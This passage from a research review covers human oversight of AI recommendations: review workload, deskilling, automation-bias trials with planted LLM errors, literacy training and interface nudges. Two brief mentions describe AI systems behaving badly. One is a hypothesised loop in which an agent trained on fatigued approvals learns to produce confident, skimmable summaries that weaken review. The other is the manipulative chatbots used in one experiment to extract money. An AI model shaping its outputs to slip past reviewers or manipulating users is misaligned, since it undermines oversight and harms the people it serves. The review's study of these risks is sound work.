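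Longer hours explain only part of the increase. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and their off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11%. This is consistent with Ye's account of work spreading into the evening, though the change was modest.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Each reviewer's load therefore roughly doubled, and the reviews changed.

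| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to read only a fixed amount carefully, and to have approved the extra work without reading it as closely.

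The percentages don't show how the counts changed, because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If the earlier shares also applied in early 2025, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39), so the total amount of careful review increased. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

None of this produced a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. These results are evidence against the expectation that thinner review causes immediate harm.

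He and colleagues interpret them only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is a weaker measure of quality when reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts are a small share of a growing total, the AI label may be applied more often to safer changes, and none of these measures captures outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. A revert also requires somebody to notice a problem. The comments that disappeared may have caught few serious defects, the automated reviewers may have caught those defects instead, or nobody may have found them yet.

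Among changes submitted by the same person in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations. Reviewers there looked at AI-written changes less often than at others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A small number of very prolific people probably account for it.

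Two studies of open-source projects disagree about how much AI-assisted code goes unreviewed. In January, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got the quickest approval. In July, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost no code without review, whether people or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own) had written it. Both findings can be right if a few very active projects merge most of the unreviewed code, because the July study calculated a rate for each project before comparing them.

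In the same study, projects that skipped any reviews accepted 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. Reviewers seem to save their attention for changes that could do more damage.

The benefits officer would face higher stakes than these developers. A bad change to a program often makes something fail, and a colleague can reverse it within hours. A tenant who wrongly loses housing support may have moved out before anyone reviews the file again.

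### Does using AI wear away skill?

An officer who has calculated claimants' incomes for ten years can recognise a wrong total, but she may be worse at it after two years of approving totals from software. The best-known evidence for this kind of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one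 adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. Someone who looked only at the later period would conclude that AI had improved detection by about 3 points, although detection was no better than before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason.

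The researchers assume that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But they compared two periods and did not randomly choose which doctors used AI, so other changes could explain the fall. The most obvious is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed up appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the adjustments for age and sex missed. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether the doctors were hurrying.

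Detection also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The change among the men could easily be due to chance. Detection fell most at centres that had started with high rates, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

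Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that factors other than AI might have influenced the study's results (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and calls this one an early signal.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

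| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval corresponds to a final rate of roughly 23% to 31%, so a fall of more than about 5 points is unlikely. The fall in Poland was 6 points, though on a different measure.

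The two studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got used to AI pointing out adenomas rather than forgotten how to find them. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the software, since it hadn't improved their results.

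In a benefits office, a lapse in attention that ends when the software is unavailable would affect the officer on the morning of a system failure. A lasting loss of skill would also affect every ordinary review, because she would have less and less to compare the recommendation with.

### Oversight as a job

Reviewers' accounts suggest that checking an AI system's work can be unpleasant even when it is brief. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops held in 2025 with psychologists and computer scientists, in groups of three. Each group was told that university rules required a person to oversee an AI system's exam marking. They had 20 minutes to check its marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

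Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out what the AI was bad at and look for those mistakes, or to focus on students near a grade boundary. Some chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which suggests that reviewers who pick their own cases may miss the risky ones.

When asked what would help, participants said they wanted to know what their role was, how the AI reached its marks and what other reviewers were doing. They also wanted their contribution to matter. This last request bears directly on agency, because a person who believes her review changes nothing has little reason to form her own judgement. The session lasted two hours and had a dozen participants, so it cannot show how a year of such work affects people.

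Large surveys cover many more workers but measure agency only indirectly. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. More than half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. These answers describe habits, mostly those of people using AI tools for their own tasks, so they do not show whether a reviewer feels able to disagree with a system her employer has bought. Someone who never checks the output may sincerely report that she is free to reject it, even though she has never tried.

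A more useful survey would ask reviewers whether they changed the last recommendation they thought was wrong, how long that took, and how their manager responded. The answers would distinguish people who rarely disagree from people who have learned to keep quiet.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) link workload, skill and agency in one argument, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, presents no new data. It concerns AI agents, whose users often have to approve individual actions.

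The argument starts from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so she is least prepared for the rare emergency when she has to step in. Agents make this worse, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because they produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users face one approval request after another and stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake, and newcomers may never acquire those skills.

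The last step is a feedback loop, which can form if developers train an agent on its users' approvals. Tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, so the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. Something similar could happen in the benefits office without agents. If the software is wrong on 10% of files, the officer catches 24% of those errors, and the supplier retrains the software on her decisions, then 7.6% of all files will enter the new training data as errors she approved.

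Some steps have much stronger evidence than others. The claim about volume is the best supported because it matches what happened at He and colleagues' company. The claim that approval becomes automatic also fits their figures, but reviewers who approve without comment may have read the change and found nothing wrong.

Skill loss has weaker support. The Polish study is consistent with it, but the Norwegian trial is not consistent with lasting loss. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, and developers' accounts of tedious review work. Neither measures whether a reviewer catches fewer errors after a year in the job. Most of this research is also about using AI rather than overseeing it. A doctor whose software marks polyps still searches the bowel herself, while a person who approves an agent's actions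 may do none of the original task. Overseers could therefore lose more skill than users, but nobody has shown that they do.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop only as a possibility. Shaw and Nave found that people adopted most of a chatbot's wrong answers, and called this cognitive surrender. Their finding makes the first half of the loop plausible, but it does not show that training on such approvals has made any system harder to oversee.

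Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan in progress. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. The Norwegian results give some support to the view that people will adapt.

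Mitchell and colleagues respond to two more objections. They partly agree that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that reading an explanation uses attention that is already running out. They reply to the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that it assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences is limited by the attention of the people giving them.

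Their title is easier to defend than their slogan. AI did push people out of the loop at He and colleagues' company, where about a third of changes received no human review. But this happened because output grew faster than the number of reviewers and the company chose to send the surplus to automated review. The records contain no evidence that its developers had become worse at reading code.

If volume is the main problem, reviewers given enough time should catch as many errors as they used to, but if oversight has eroded their skill, they will keep missing errors even with that time. A council could test this by randomly assigning officers to spend a year either approving the software's decisions or deciding claims themselves, then giving both groups the same difficult files with no recommendation and no deadline.

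## Trials of data and AI literacy training

An organisation whose reviewers miss errors will often train them before it hires more reviewers or changes the software. The training can have three aims. It can teach reviewers how data and AI systems fail, for instance that a fraud flag may be wrong three times in four. It can teach them to spot such failures in the cases they review. And it can get them to act on what they spot by overriding the recommendation, even when this takes longer or annoys their manager.

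Progress on one aim may not carry over to the others. Suppose the officer knows about the kinds of fault that cause 60% of the software's errors, spots half of the faults she knows about, and overrides 80% of those she spots. Her catch rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%. A course that raises the first figure to 90% adds 30 points to her score on a knowledge test but only 12 points to her catch rate, bringing it to 36%. If the software errs on 10% of files and the course also makes her suspicious enough to change an extra 1.3% of correct recommendations, she introduces about as many new errors as the course helps her remove.

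A test at the end of the course would miss all this, and many courses don't even have one. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Train Yourself as an LLM* that developers of AI literacy tools typically evaluate them by asking people to rate their own literacy.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

The computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians trained in AI literacy respond to incorrect AI advice. Their trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models (LLMs) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

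Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half of the physicians could see the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. The trial's entry in a public register, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

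Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. According to the researchers' registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

Physicians given unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). Physicians given unmodified advice also put the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

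These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points. Consulting GPT-4o was also optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The errors could not have misled the rest, so the loss among physicians who looked at a wrong recommendation would be closer to 40 points. This estimate is rough, because those who chose to look may have been less sure of themselves to begin with.

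The score reflects a physician's final answer, so it combines the second and third aims of training. A physician who noticed the error but still included it in the answer gets the same score as one who never noticed it. But physicians in this trial could disagree without annoying a manager or filling in a form, so they probably either failed to spot the errors or didn't check for them.

Haste is a less likely explanation. The time limit allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and physicians in an earlier trial by the same group, with the same limit, used about 10. The researchers listed time constraints among the things that can worsen automation bias, but everyone had the same limit, so the trial cannot show whether a tighter one, such as the benefits officer's seven minutes, would have done more harm.

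### The groups that were missing

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove the harm from wrong advice. It does not show whether training reduced that harm, because untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or as many as 30.

To find out whether training reduced the harm from errors, the researchers would have needed to assign both training and errors at random, giving four groups. They had planned for 50 physicians to detect an 8-point difference between two groups. Detecting that training had reduced the harm by 8 points would take about four times as many, because the estimate is a difference between two differences, each with its own sampling error. The trial would therefore need about 200 physicians, half of whom would have to take the course.

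In their reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information has this effect whatever its source, so the result need not have anything to do with automation. A physician who reads a wrong opinion from a consultant may well do just as badly. Settling this would require another group, like the one in the Greek grading experiment, that received the same wrong recommendations attributed to a human colleague.

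The objection seems right, and it fits the experiments on deference, in which the label "AI" usually made little difference. Although it doesn't make the patients any safer, it does affect what a course should teach. Lessons on how LLMs fail are sensible if people trust machines too much, but if they trust any confident advice too much, they need a habit of checking, and much of the time spent on LLMs doesn't address the problem.

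A third missing group is physicians without any AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), an abstract for a talk, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group also had GPT-4o. The trial therefore compared flawed advice with good advice and did not test whether flawed advice is worse than none.

### Trained doctors with and without an LLM

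The group's earlier trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include physicians without AI. The researchers trained 60 physicians in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, then randomly gave half of them access to an LLM. Fifty-eight finished the trial.

| Trial | Physicians' training | AI advice | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
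| Access trial | Trained | None | 42.6% |
| Access trial | Trained | LLM available | 71.4% |
| Planted-error trial | Trained | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | 73.3% |
| Planted-error trial | Trained | Unmodified | 84.9% |

Access to the LLM raised scores by 27.5 points after adjustment and made almost no difference to the time taken. Qazi's abstract attributes this gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention". That can't be right as stated, because every doctor received the training and only access to the LLM was randomly assigned. The 27.5 points are the benefit of LLM access for doctors who have had the training. Some of that benefit may depend on the training, but the trial could not show how much.

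Flawed advice may well have been better than none *on average* for these doctors, as it was for Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, although the patients harmed by the bad advice are not the ones who gain from the good. Physicians whose advice was wrong half the time in one trial scored about 31 points more than physicians with no AI in the other. The two groups with ordinary LLM advice also differed by 13.5 points between the trials, which gives an idea of how much the cases, the participants and the way they received the advice can matter. Allowing for that difference leaves about 17 points.

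An older American trial seems at first to supply the missing comparison with untrained doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to an LLM. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the American doctors who used it achieved about an eighth of the possible improvement. In the Pakistani access trial, physicians who used the LLM gained 27.5 points and the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher still, so they achieved about 70% of a possible 39-point improvement.

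Either training or the doctors' unaided scores might explain the contrast. Doctors who score 74% unaided have less to gain than those who score 43%, and better reasons to stick to their own opinion. The trials also differed in their models, cases and health systems, so comparing them cannot establish what caused the contrast.

In the access trial, physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), where Qazi works. Qazi said that these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who knew which cases these were, and relied on the AI for the rest, could have scored higher than both the AI and her colleagues. The average doctor scored below the AI, so she did not know which cases they were.

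### Does knowing about AI protect people?

Researchers who cannot assign training can still test whether people who know more about AI behave differently. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

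Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 22% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. If their account is right, a short course could do harm by taking an officer from knowing very little about AI to knowing just enough to be overconfident.

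The evidence for that conclusion is limited. The curve compares different people rather than following the same people over time. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the low figure at the top end is based on very few people. Like a bare override rate, the curve also fails to distinguish between switches made when the advice was right and those made when it was wrong.

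Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later separated right advice from wrong in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were of similar age and had been to university.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain the cadets' lower overreliance.

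The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but AI knowledge and experience did not predict who made the error once the researchers accounted for group. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% right in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, which is close to chance. People who can do the task have more reason to keep their own answer. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict errors either, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. West Point also selects its cadets, so they may have differed from the public before any training.

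Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected *correct* AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This may not show that training cuts overreliance but leaves wrongful overrides unchanged, because the count seems to include people who were right the first time, received AI advice that matched their answer, and had no reason to change it. The 1,592 public trials in the analysis are about as many as *all* the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%). Kahn and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

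Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. A data-literate reviewer should ask how well a system has been tested. But in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. A supplier's brochure could mislead an officer in the same way, and she could check its claims only against results from her own office.

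### Literate and overconfident

People who know more about AI can also be worse at judging their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with the help of an AI. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people normally do on these problems, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

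This finding concerns the first of the three aims and shows how pursuing that aim might work against the second. An officer who believes she works extremely well with the software has little reason to open the file. Similarly, the Greek teachers whose marks depended on the AI label were those who rated their own technological literacy highly. Both findings are correlations, however. People who use AI all day may score well on a literacy questionnaire and also be confident by temperament, in which case a course would not make a modest person overconfident.

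Trainers can easily test how a course affects participants' overconfidence. They can ask participants to estimate how many errors they caught in an exercise, then tell them the actual number. If the course raises the estimates more than the number of errors caught, it has made the overconfidence worse.

### Tutorials assigned at random

Two experiments randomly assigned the literacy lesson itself, which the Pakistani trials did not do. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave laypeople different tutorials, or none, before they made decisions with help from a machine-learning model. Some of the cases were unlike the model's training data, and models tend to be less reliable on such cases.

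The tutorials helped people who were good at the task themselves, who relied less on the model for the unfamiliar cases if they had seen a tutorial about that particular model. Those who were weak at the task did not change, whichever tutorial they saw. Because this evidence is about behaviour, it covers both spotting a problem and acting on it. It suggests that literacy is most useful to people who already have some expertise. An officer who knows the housing rules can act on a warning that the software is poor at self-employed claims, while a new recruit may only become more worried.

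Fan and colleagues tested a different kind of lesson in December 2025, with 274 American adults recruited online. Half spent about 15 minutes playing the part of an LLM in training, predicting the next word in a sentence, imitating example answers, and choosing the responses that human raters would reward. The others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without a good reason, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel.

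Compared with the video, the role-play raised self-rated AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. Role-play participants also had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot's request. In the video group, 32.4% paid the chatbot that solicited money for nothing in return; 42% lower odds would reduce that to about 22%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), the 95% confidence interval ranges from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, and participants knew that no real money would change hands.

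Oddly, literacy did not explain the change. People who rated their literacy higher were no harder to persuade than others, and trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. The role-play affected behaviour in some way that the questionnaire did not detect. One mundane possibility is that the exercise, which included examples of manipulative messages, put participants on their guard a few minutes before they met a manipulative chatbot.

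This makes it harder to evaluate a course by questionnaire. Scores can rise alongside better behavior without causing it, and presumably they can also rise when behavior doesn't improve.

Fan and colleagues also found less persuasion in the charity and hotel scenarios, where there was little wrong with agreeing. They acknowledge this as a possible limitation, though people who had done the role-play rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. The equivalent in a benefits office would be an officer who, after training, overrides all recommendations slightly more often, including correct ones.

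### Practising with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared two ways of teaching people that an automated aid can fail. The 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some participants only heard that the aid might be wrong, while others saw it make mistakes. All of them later worked with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis.

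In this experiment, the researchers recorded which readings each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to verify it. This let them measure whether people were checking separately from whether they got the answer right. People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but still not everything they should have. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, although many people who checked too little did not follow it.

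So practice changed the habit that comes before spotting an error. It is harder to say whether it also reduced the number of wrong diagnoses people accepted, because there were only 24 participants and they had few chances to make that mistake.

Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) found a more complicated result when they trained 45 people on a similar simulation. Some practised with automation that never failed, some with automation that misdiagnosed faults, and some with automation that missed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had practised with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. They had learned to watch for faults that the automation didn't report, but now it was also reporting the wrong faults. The training had also produced different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test.

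An officer who has practised finding forged bank statements that the software missed may therefore not be ready for a confident recommendation to refuse an honest claimant. The exercises have to include the kinds of failure the real system produces, so somebody has to know what those are.

Training that focuses on an AI system's faults also risks making people rely on it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an experiment in which 234 people "debugged" an AI system before working with it, on the theory that looking for its weaknesses would teach them when to rely on it. They relied on it less overall but were no better at telling good advice from bad, possibly because they had seen its faults early. A training exercise made up entirely of errors would probably have the same effect, because it would teach people that the recommendation is always wrong, when in the office it is usually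 right.

### Data literacy itself

The lessons in these trials were all about AI or automation. None of the trials tested whether teaching caseworkers, managers or clinicians to read rates, samples and missing data helped them catch more of an AI system's errors.

Older evidence suggests that the skill can be taught, at least as far as the first aim. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) describes a training session with 160 gynaecologists. They chose from four answers to how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given how common the disease is and how often the test errs. The best answer was about 1 in 10. Before the training, 21% chose it, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. After learning to restate the percentages as numbers of women, 87% did. Jenny, Keller and Gigerenzer (2018)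 later found a large improvement among German medical students after a 90-minute class.

The mammogram question has the same structure as the officer's fraud flag, so it is encouraging that an afternoon's teaching can correct the mistake. But the doctors were given all the numbers and asked for one calculation. An officer looking at a fraud flag does not have the numbers in front of them, and nothing on the screen prompts them to calculate. The session also did not test whether the gynaecologists treated any patient differently afterwards.

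Experience with data does not replace such a test. The European recruiters and bankers who regularly worked with data still passed on a bias they could see on the screen, which was mostly a failure of the third aim.

Medical schools have started to try exercises that combine teaching about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot. It notes that evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited. Qazi's group is now testing a nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians, as described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

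A trial of data literacy training for benefits officers could measure knowledge, fault-spotting and decisions separately at little extra cost. The council would train a random half of its officers and give everyone the same 60 old files, some with wrong recommendations. All officers would take a short quiz to test their knowledge. Most would then mark anything doubtful in each file before deciding, to show which faults they notice. Their decisions would show whether they reject wrong recommendations and accept correct ones. Marking might itself make officers more careful, so some in each half should decide without it. If trained officers did better on the quiz but marked no more faults than the others, the council would need exercises with real files. If they marked the faults but accepted the wrong recommendations anyway, it would need to talk to their managers.

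## Trials of review procedures, and how to build a training programme

Besides training reviewers, an organisation can change the review procedure by altering what appears on the screen, when it appears, and whether the software makes a recommendation.

### A traffic light on each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, Qazi's group asked 72 AI-trained physicians to work through six cases adapted from real ones. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three cases. One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a nudge, a change to the screen that steers people without removing any options.

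The nudge had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a confidence rating for the recommendation on the screen, with a coloured light. Three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

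Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered trained physicians' scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may have recovered roughly half of that loss, if the two trials are comparable. The nudge trial tested both parts together, so it can't show whether the lights, the accuracy figure or the combination helped.

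The 7.6-point gain is an average over all recommendations, half of which were bad. Suppose the nudge raised scores by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 where it was right, because the lights also made physicians doubt good advice. The average gain would be 7.5 points, close to the actual 7.6. With software that gives wrong advice on one file in ten, the same nudge would lower the average by 2.5 points. A council would need separate results for right and wrong recommendations before copying the nudge.

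### When the light is wrong

The light is itself a prediction, so it can be wrong. If it shows green for a wrong recommendation, it draws the reviewer's attention away from a file that needs it. Showing red for a sound recommendation only wastes a few minutes.

Suppose the benefits officer has 4 minutes per file, fully checks the 12 red files out of 60 and glances at the rest. In the time-budget model, choosing files well can raise her catch rate from 24% to 45%. But if none of the files with errors are red, it falls to 10%.

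The errors that the lights miss may also be the ones the software states most confidently. One of the three models that rated the recommendations was GPT-5.1, which is too closely related to ChatGPT-5.1 to provide an independent check. The other two may make some of the same mistakes, since language models are trained on similar text. The researchers inserted the errors in the trial themselves, and the models might be worse at detecting errors that a language model produced.

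Lights can even create a disparity between groups. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 10% of entitled applicants in both groups, but the light turns red for 80% of these errors in group A and 20% in group B. The officer would catch 66% of the errors in group A and 24% in group B, leaving wrongful refusal rates of 3.4% and 7.6%.

A green light means that several sources agree, and people seem to find agreement persuasive whether or not it indicates accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

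Agreement was therefore unrelated to whether the advice was correct, yet people who could see that the two assessments agreed followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. In many real systems agreement does indicate accuracy, so the experiment is a deliberately hard case. But an officer could easily face a similar one, for example if a fraud flag rests on two databases that agree because one copied an old address from the other.

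Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability. This seems sensible, though they did not test it in their experiment. Written explanations improved people's decisions, but apparently by making them follow the AI more, which helps when the AI is right three times in four.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that even the colours on a screen can lead a reviewer to accept a decision too quickly. The paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data.

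### Answering before seeing the advice

Recording one's own answer first is one version of cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it. In a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

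In one version of cognitive forcing, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them and compared them with two designs that showed the suggestion immediately.

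| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrate, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

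Overall accuracy hardly changed even though people corrected more of the wrong suggestions, which suggests that they did worse on the right ones. The implied drop is from about 72% to 67%, though sampling error could account for it. If the drop is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with software that is wrong on one file in ten, because the officer would gain about 2 percentage points overall from the wrong recommendations and lose about 4.5 from the right ones.

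Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An office that chooses a screen by asking staff which one they prefer may therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

Later evidence is mixed. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues using puzzles about aliens, people under time pressure overrelied on the AI less when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. But they also took about a third longer over each puzzle, which may explain some of the benefit, and an officer with a fixed number of files doesn't have that extra time.

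### Heart sounds from a failing system

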